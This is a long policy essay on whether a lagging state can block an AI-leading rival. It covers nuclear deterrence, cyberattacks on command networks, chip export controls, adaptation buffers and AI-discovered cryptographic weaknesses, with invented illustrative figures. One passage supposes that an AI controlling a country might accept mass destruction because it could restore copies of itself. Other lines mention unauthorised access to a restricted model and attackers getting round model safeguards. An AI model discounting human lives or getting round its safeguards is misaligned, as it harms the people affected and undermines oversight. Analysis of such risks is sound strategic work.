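The leader could try to stop the follower's order to fire its weapons rather than destroy the weapons themselves. AI has progressed fastest in software, where defence is harder than the follower's advantages at sea might suggest.

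Suppose the follower's command network has 1,000 flaws that an attacker could use, and the follower's AI finds and fixes 95 per cent of them. Fifty remain, and the attacker needs only one. If the leader's model has a 10 per cent chance of finding each remaining flaw, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one. Fixing 99 per cent would leave ten flaws and a 65 per cent chance. The chance would fall to 10 per cent only if the follower fixed 99.9 per cent, leaving a single flaw.

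Good defensive AI therefore helps little here until it is nearly perfect, unless the attacker has to get through several barriers. With three independent barriers of ten flaws each, the leader's chance of getting through all of them is 28 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a single barrier. This benefit disappears if all three run the same software and share the same flaw.

Defence can be a fixed threshold when a computer has proved that a program meets its specification. However much the attacker's model improves, it cannot find a flaw that the proof rules out. But the specification can contain mistakes, and the proof may not cover the hardware or the people who operate it. This approach is much better suited to a small program that checks launch codes than to a national power grid, whose software changes constantly.

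The other is a system that the attacker cannot reach. Fearon recommends stricter air gaps, which keep a computer physically separate from outside networks, along with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Air gaps can fail, as when the Stuxnet virus reached isolated systems. Still, an attacker who probes an isolated network risks discovery, and the defender can then fix the flaw. Winter-Levy notes that the attacker also has to practise on a model of the network, whose details are secret.

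A successful attack on the command network may delay retaliation but not prevent it. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including deep bunkers and aircraft. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Pimpale thinks an AI leader could delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers, but doubts it could cut off missile silos connected by many buried cables. He estimates that killing the national leadership would gain an attacker about ten minutes. Even a short delay would help an AI leader whose missiles were already on their way, so a cyberattack is more dangerous as part of a larger strike than on its own.

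A follower could respond by automating retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with its Dead Hand system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the argument that such systems strengthen deterrence because a first strike on the command network could not prevent a response. Such systems also add the risk that a false alarm will trigger retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that opponents can manipulate today's AI systems, and that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A follower would usually do better to add independent ways for people to send the order to retaliate.

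Civilian networks are much harder to protect than nuclear forces, because a follower cannot isolate its banks, hospitals and power companies or prove all their software correct. A leader may therefore still be able to cause serious disruption even if the follower's nuclear forces are safe. A threat of nuclear war over a blackout is barely credible, so the leader could pressure the follower with attacks too minor to justify nuclear retaliation.

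### Outgrowing a rival

Economic growth is another route to dominance, and neither hidden submarines nor secure software can block it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways superintelligence might change the balance of power: a "wonder weapon" that defeats every enemy system, and economic growth on an entirely new scale.

Fearon and Winter-Levy both use North Korea to argue that growth gives a leader little control over a nuclear state. By Winter-Levy's figures, the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but have been unable to make it give up its weapons. This is strong evidence that wealth alone does not force a nuclear state to surrender what it values most, but weaker evidence that such a state can remain independent in everything else, since North Korea relies on China for coal and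 food.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a leader might gradually use its wealth to build overwhelming conventional forces, damage the follower's industry through deniable attacks, and demand concessions one at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. It might also use AI to persuade the follower's leaders that resistance was hopeless. Defensive AI could counter this persuasion by checking claims and pointing out manipulation. The essay tentatively predicts that this defense would work, because the follower's leaders would trust their own AI more than the rival's, and their own AI could argue for the truth.

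The strategy is risky for the leader, which cannot know which demand will provoke a war. A government might tolerate large economic losses and then go to war over a minor insult. Nuclear weapons therefore slow this kind of pressure but don't stop it.

Growth can also help a leader overcome a deterrent directly. Suppose the leader's economy is twice the size of the follower's and grows 30 per cent a year, while the follower's grows 5 per cent. After ten years, the leader's economy is about 17 times the size of the follower's. If the follower then spends 2 per cent of its output on missiles, and the leader must spend ten dollars to counter each dollar of that, the leader needs only about 1.2 per cent of its own output, even though the cost-exchange ratio favours the follower.

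Such growth rates are far above anything a large economy has sustained, so this danger is distant. But a deterrent protects a follower only temporarily. To stay safe for decades, the follower must also keep its own economy growing in the meantime.

### Whether the gap or the level counts

Delaney argues that a country's safety or dominance depends on the gap in AI capabilities between it and its rivals, not on reaching any particular level. On this view, little would change if the United States developed superintelligence a week before China, but a large enough gap could be decisive. A follower could have excellent AI by today's standards and still be in danger if the leader's were far better.

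However, the gap matters only if it lets the leader defeat a particular defence. Much better AI may not help the leader destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, but it could be decisive against a defence that relies on misleading the leader's sensors. The table separates defences whose requirements stay fairly constant from those that have to improve as the leader's AI improves.

| Follower's defence | How the leader could defeat it | Does the follower need better AI as the leader improves? |
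|---|---|---|
| Deep bunkers | Much more powerful bombs that penetrate the ground | No |
| Submarines at sea | Continuous tracking of every one | Partly, to avoid new sensors |
| Decoys for launchers and warheads | Recognising the real ones | Yes |
| Isolated launch controls | Insiders or infected equipment | Only a little |
| Secure civilian networks | One flaw that the follower has missed | Yes |

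Delaney's argument applies almost fully to a follower that relies mostly on decoys and network security, because that follower faces a moving threshold. A follower that relies on depth, distance and several independent ways to deliver a weapon faces something closer to a fixed threshold. Delaney accepts part of this point, naming nuclear weapons as the main reason even superintelligence might not bring a decisive advantage. Even an attack by swarms of tiny drones on missile launchers could leave dozens of warheads usable.

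### Copying the leader's strategy

If the danger is a gap between leader and follower, a follower might hope to stay safe by copying whatever the leader does. A 2019 post from AI safety research, Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption*, seems to support this. Christiano imagines that an AI hostile to humanity controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Suppose people split into 99 groups, and each is as skilled as the AI at gaining influence. The situation is then symmetrical, so all 100 parties should finish with equal shares, which leaves people with 99 per cent of the total.

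The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. Christiano's version likewise assumes that people can copy any strategy the AI uses.

Under this argument, a leader can keep its share of influence, but a follower may not be able to. A leader with ten times the follower's resources can divide them into ten parts and use the follower's strategy with each. The follower cannot rely on copying the leader, because a strategy that works with ten units of resources may fail with one. Hiding submarines works on a small scale, but a space-based missile shield does not, because it needs interceptors all around the Earth before it can stop even a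 few missiles. If every strategy worked equally well at any scale, the follower could keep its one-eleventh share of influence.

Copying also requires the follower to notice and understand the leader's strategy in time. The symmetry argument applies to dividing a fixed total of influence, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys things both sides value. A follower with nuclear weapons can therefore be safer than its share of resources suggests, and a follower without any such threat may be less safe. Strategy-stealing gives a follower good reason to study and adapt the leader's methods, but little reason to feel secure with a tenth of the leader's resources.

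### From a defensive model to a working defence

A model that can design a good decoy does not protect anyone until a factory has built the decoys and soldiers have learned to use them. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress gives the leader a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, the threatened state is vulnerable for a time.

The length of that window is easy to calculate if both sides start building as soon as they have a good enough model:

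window = follower's lag + follower's building time − leader's building time

The follower is safe if the result is zero or less. The table uses a lag of seven months, the average for Chinese models since 2023. The three years for tracking submarines and the six for new submarines come from the middle of Pimpale's ranges, and the other building times are invented.

| Leader's project | Leader's building time | Follower's response | Follower's building time | Window |
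|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that tracks submarines | 3 years | Decoys and defensive drones | 2 years | None, with 5 months to spare |
| System that tracks submarines | 3 years | New submarines | 6 years | 3.6 years |
| Software that finds launchers in existing pictures | 3 months | More shelters and dummy launchers | 1 year | 16 months |

In all three cases the follower's AI is equally far behind, but the result ranges from safety to more than three years of danger. Closing the lag would shorten each window by only seven months. A follower with slow shipyards would gain more from faster construction than from a better model.

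The third project is especially worrying because the follower might not notice it. A new satellite network or missile shield is visible for years before it is complete, so the follower can start responding before its own AI catches up. The follower would get no such warning of software that analyses pictures the leader already has. Pimpale also suggests that a leader could hide submarine-detecting radar in ordinary communications satellites. Followers therefore need some defences before they know of a specific threat.

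Such windows have opened before. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, and American microphones on the seabed could hear them. The Soviet Union later built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines in defended waters near home. The United States responded by towing listening equipment behind ships and tapping Soviet cables. In the mid-1980s, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet was confident that he knew where the Soviet missile submarines were. By 2018, a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could reliably find China's missile submarines.

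The episode supports both sides of the argument. It shows that even a superpower can adapt too slowly to keep its submarines hidden. But Winter-Levy says the American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming first strike, because the Soviet Union had other weapons and finding submarines was only part of what such a strike required.

AI could shorten building times for both sides, but the gains will be uneven. Fearon expects the country that best uses AI to reorganise its defence industry to benefit most militarily, and how well a country does this depends on its government and companies as well as its models. Follower states with good factories, such as China, may therefore turn a slightly worse model into working defences sooner than the leader can turn a better one into weapons.

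A race between new weapons and defences is dangerous even if the defences succeed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but warns of a destabilising arms race. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis. That fear might also tempt a follower to attack the leader's AI before the window opens.

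### When blocking works and when it fails

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares three kinds of nuclear follower. It argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, even after winning the race to build human-level AI. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it can use its own AI to improve its defences, and each improvement gives it time to make the next. Delay is much less useful to a follower that has no AI industry to improve its defences.

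Russia has a large nuclear arsenal but almost no AI industry. Pimpale expects its armed forces to use open-weight models that are several years behind the frontier. That may be too pessimistic, since the best open-weight models were only months behind in 2026. Russia would still need chips to run them and factories to build what they design. Its arsenal should protect it from a disarming strike even after its economy can no longer sustain its influence.

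Smaller nuclear powers are in more danger because a leader has fewer weapons to find and intercept. Britain, for example, relies entirely on submarines, so a breakthrough in tracking them would threaten its whole deterrent. A small power can partly offset this weakness by adding a second, very different way to retaliate, which may protect it more than better AI would.

Blocking can fail even if the follower's weapons survive, because they deter the leader only if it cares about what they threaten. One commenter on the essay points out that an AI in control of a country might accept enormous destruction, since it could restore copies of itself afterwards. A human government that depended less on its citizens' work might also take greater risks with their lives. For now, governments have strong reasons to fear losing even one city.

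A follower with somewhat worse AI can probably still prevent a leader from disarming it if it has a varied nuclear force, isolated launch controls and industry that can respond within a couple of years. It becomes vulnerable if it depends on one kind of weapon, if the leader's advance stays secret, or if its lag grows from months to many years. Defensive AI helps much less with protecting the follower's civilian networks or keeping its share of the world economy, because success there depends on how the follower compares with the leader.

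## Choosing what to do when a lead only delays the rival

A leader that can delay a follower from reaching a threshold, but not stop it, has to decide how to use the extra time. A six-month delay does very little for a government that changes nothing, but it helps a great deal if the government uses the time to secure its hospitals' networks.

### What export controls buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some experts then put American AI three years or more ahead, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

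Amodei made the case for the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. He expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips to build and could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, the United States and its allies would be the only ones with such AI, at least for a time, and might make the lead last. He argued that cheaper training does not weaken this case, because companies spend the savings on training better models.

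Graylin replies that the controls have not even preserved a long lag. He estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models was once 12 to 14 months and had narrowed to two or three months by spring 2026, while Washington was tightening the controls.

The lag could have shortened even if the controls kept chips from China. America has roughly seven times China's compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that ratio alone would give a lag of about ten months. The rest of the narrowing probably came from distillation and shared methods, which chip controls don't restrict. Without the controls, the lag might have been even shorter.

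Amodei and Graylin are partly arguing about different payoffs. For an ability with a fixed threshold, such as breaking into neglected networks, the controls only delay the follower. They preserve more of the leader's advantage in automated research or total economic output, where having more chips still helps after both sides have crossed the threshold. Graylin accepts that in a direct conflict some controls could provide time to adapt at home, coordinate with allies and harden the armed forces.

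By spring 2026, the US government had loosened its controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Chinese government then required companies to get approval before buying, and remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that none had been sold. The Chinese government was by then also limiting its own developers' access to chips, perhaps to protect domestic chipmakers. A forecast of when China will cross a threshold therefore has to account for both governments' decisions.

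A lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Graylin reports that the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for sensitive work. If approval takes the leader 12 months, a follower that is eight months behind but needs only two months for approval will put an equally good model into service two months before the leader. In that case, faster approval would help the leader more than tighter chip controls.

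By July 2026, Chow found Washington divided over three further questions: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Only the first does much to affect when China crosses a threshold, because access to a model makes distillation possible. Banning a Chinese model in America might protect American users or developers, but it would not change China's abilities.

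### Using the time to adapt

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argues that because any given ability gets cheaper to reach over time, keeping a dangerous one from everyone forever would require control over more and more people and computers. She would rather treat the delay as a limited period to prepare for a world where many people have the ability.

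How much a buffer is worth depends on the pace of repairs. Suppose that defenders fix a constant share of the remaining vulnerable systems each month:

| Share fixed each month | Still vulnerable after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 78% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

Making repairs at 10 per cent a month for six months achieves as much as making them at 5 per cent a month for twelve. Doubling the pace of repairs is therefore worth about as much as doubling the lag, and it is probably cheaper, because doubling the lag through compute alone requires squaring the compute ratio.

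In April 2026, Anthropic tried to create such a buffer by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

Part of the buffer disappeared almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about as good at hacking as Mythos, and Graylin points out that anyone could use it. He also mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. A company that holds back a model gains only a little time if its closest competitor releases an equivalent one.

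But GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so attackers who couldn't get round them still had to wait for an open-weight model. Kimi K3 was the first to take over the same simulated network as Mythos, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. If defenders fixed 5 per cent of vulnerable systems a month, 84 per cent would still have been vulnerable by then. Suppliers can produce fixes much faster, but each customer still has to install them.

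Fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The fixes were already public, so the model could study them to find the flaws. A supplier can avoid this by publishing a fix only when the update is ready to install, though volunteers then have less chance to check the fix before users install it.

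OpenAI took a narrower approach with Astra in September. It planned a broad release but at first limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company gives up less this way than by withholding the whole model, so competitors may be more willing to do the same. The approach works only if ordinary users cannot unlock the restricted abilities.

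A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and over 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of these companies sell security products and so gain from such warnings, but lags of a few months in hacking ability support the estimate.

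### The December cryptography findings

Planning for a threat is harder when only a few organisations know what it is. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the companies want users to move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers.

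Earlier that year, in July, Anthropic's researchers used the AI model Mythos Preview to find an attack that weakens HAWK, a post-quantum method for signing documents, and another on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected a system in use, so the company could publish the details without putting anyone at risk.

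The December findings do affect algorithms in use. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the US government have named the algorithms or explained whether the findings break or only weaken them. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, but he sees no immediate threat and does not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. A follower that could exploit it is therefore more likely to be a state.

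Organisations plan to switch at very different times. The table combines the two companies' plans with deadlines from Martin and from Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

| Systems | Deadline for post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
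| Google's systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, previously 2035 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

To judge whether the first half of 2027 is soon enough, suppose the laboratories found the weaknesses on 1 October 2026 and any equally capable model could find them too. A follower that relies on open-weight models has to wait until a public closed model is as good as the laboratories' unreleased ones, and then about three months more for an open-weight model to catch up, which is the lag Raschka measured between the two.

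| Unreleased models' lead over public ones | Open-weight model can find the weaknesses | If the laboratories switch by 30 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | February 2027 | 5 months too late |
| 3 months | April 2027 | 3 months too late |
| 6 months | July 2027 | Just in time |
| 12 months | January 2028 | 6 months to spare |

Nobody outside the laboratories knows which row is closest. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for about three and a half months before the company released a comparable model to the public. With the same internal lead, an open-weight model would arrive in mid-April 2027, when some of the laboratories' systems might still be exposed. If open-weight models took six and a half months to catch up, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of their lag in hacking, rather than three, the model would arrive in August, after the switch.

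The starting date is uncertain too. The companies say only that they found the weaknesses in "recent months" and are withholding the exact timelines. If they found them in July rather than October, every date in the table is three months too late.

A state might not have to wait for open-weight models, because its own laboratories may have better unreleased ones. Every rival also knows from the announcement that there is something to find. But a discovery may take luck, skilled mathematicians or a lot of computing as well as a good model, so a follower with an equally capable model could still fail. Both laboratories are also adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping with such attacks.

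The later deadlines would be safe only with an implausibly long lead. Unreleased models would have to be four years ahead of public ones for a system that switches at the end of 2030 to be safe. Without such a lead, those deadlines make sense only if the weaknesses are impractical to exploit or much harder to find than the example assumes. The NCSC has kept its timetable, which suggests it does not expect a practical attack soon. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, so much of the remaining danger may lie in old or specialised equipment.

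For some secrets, even an immediate switch would be too late. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has a way to break the encryption. If the weaknesses affect the algorithms that keep messages private, new algorithms will not protect messages the follower has already recorded. Protecting a diplomatic cable that has to stay secret for ten years is therefore more urgent than protecting a card payment.

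The replacements also carry some risk. A separate Anthropic paper weakened the mathematical case for two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It found no practical way to break them, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. It is still sensible to switch, and to buy systems whose algorithms are easy to replace again.

The two companies oppose limits on this kind of research because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Their argument is strong if rivals would soon find the same weaknesses. But it also depends on the laboratories' security, because defenders would immediately lose that time if a spy stole the method.

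### What the follower can do

A follower can wait for an ability to get cheaper, spend more to reach it sooner, copy it or sabotage the leader. If an ability costs $1 billion today and its cost falls by a factor of 4.5 a year, waiting a year saves almost $780 million. The follower should pay the full price now only if having the ability a year earlier is worth more than that.

Copying usually costs less than independent development, but it gives the follower no quick access to an ability that the leader keeps entirely secret.

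Sabotage is more tempting when the leader's advantage would arrive suddenly. Pruet and colleagues imagine a nation that is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple its rival's AI. If more computing power brings gradual gains, the follower loses little by waiting and has time to respond. If an abrupt gain could give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower may see an attack as less harmful than waiting.

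The table uses invented numbers for the follower's expected losses. The follower loses 10 units from the leader's new ability if gains are gradual and 80 if they are abrupt. Spending or copying to catch up sooner halves that loss but adds 10 units. Sabotage has an even chance of preventing the loss but brings retaliation that adds 30 units.

| Follower's choice | Expected loss, gradual gains | Expected loss, abrupt gains |
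|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 80 |
| Catch up sooner | 15 | 50 |
| Sabotage the leader | 35 | 70 |

The follower should wait if it expects gradual gains and try to catch up if it expects abrupt ones. If it is unsure, catching up is better than waiting once the chance of abrupt gains exceeds one in seven. Sabotage would be the best choice only if the follower could not catch up and thought abrupt gains more than 71 per cent likely.

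Export controls can make sabotage more attractive to the follower because they make catching up harder. A leader that imposes strict controls therefore has reason to protect its data centres and to convince the follower that it has no plans to disarm them. Better defences for the follower also reduce the danger. If they cut its loss from an abrupt gain to 40 units, the follower loses 40 by waiting and 50 by sabotage, so it should wait even if it cannot catch up.

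Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. The cryptography findings fit this description. The best response to a spike usually addresses that specific capability. For example, a follower whose encryption is at risk would do better to replace it than to attack the leader's data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on the threat of sabotage. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and bombing data centres only as a last resort. Each state would expect this response, so none would try.

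The main criticism is that rivals may not know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI can improve through many small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre. A state could then strike on a false alarm or discover a real breakthrough too late. Supporters can reply that spies may learn of work that satellites cannot detect, and that the largest training runs still need large buildings.

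Sabotage also delays a leader less than the damage might suggest. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, destroying even 90 per cent of its chips sets it back by only a year. The time needed to rebuild would add to the delay, but the leader would still have its methods and any copies of its models stored elsewhere. The follower would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk war.

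An agreement could reduce the fear without an attack. Graylin compares the rivalry to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. He thinks America is making this mistake by pursuing superintelligence while China collects smaller, surer gains from everyday uses of AI. The comparison assumes that one country cannot catch the stag alone, but people who expect a decisive advantage dispute this. His case for talks is stronger, since even rivals in an arms race can benefit from knowing what would provoke the other to attack.

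### Two costly mistakes

A leader can waste money and time protecting its relative compute lead after the capability that matters has already spread. By the end of 2026, for example, an open-weight model could sometimes take over a small, neglected network. A government that tightened chip controls to protect such networks would do little to stop attackers who already had the model, and would do more good by replacing a hospital's outdated scanners.

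Fogelson and colleagues explain why the choice of measure can lead to opposite policies. If the measure that matters has an upper limit, top-level ability spreads to many actors. Regulators then need all of them to comply, or must enforce rules through hardware, which would take new technology and a lot of political will. If the measure has no limit, probably only a few wealthy developers will have top-level ability, and regulators can concentrate on them.

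The opposite mistake is to give up a compute lead that would have been decisive. A government might see that its models and a rival's get similar scores, conclude that the contest is over and sell the rival as many chips as it will buy. But Heim argues that a country that can run many more copies of an equally good model has more power. Suppose the outcome depends on the compute ratio and the exponent in the contest formula is 1. If chip sales reduce the ratio from 7:1 to 2:1, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 67 per cent.

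The two mistakes may not be equally harmful. Suppose the leader loses 20 units by guarding a ratio that no longer matters and 60 by conceding one that is still decisive. The leader should keep guarding the ratio unless it is more than 75 per cent sure that the ratio no longer matters. If guarding also takes money from urgent repairs, raising the loss from the first mistake to 60 units, the leader should stop once it is more than 50 per cent sure.

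A leader that is unsure should also consider which decisions it can reverse. It can refuse a chip sale today and approve it next year, but it cannot recall chips it has sold. Refusing also has lasting effects because, as Graylin argues, it encourages the follower to build its own chip industry. Renting out computing power is a compromise. The leader can end the rental in a crisis, but the follower may keep any models it has already trained.
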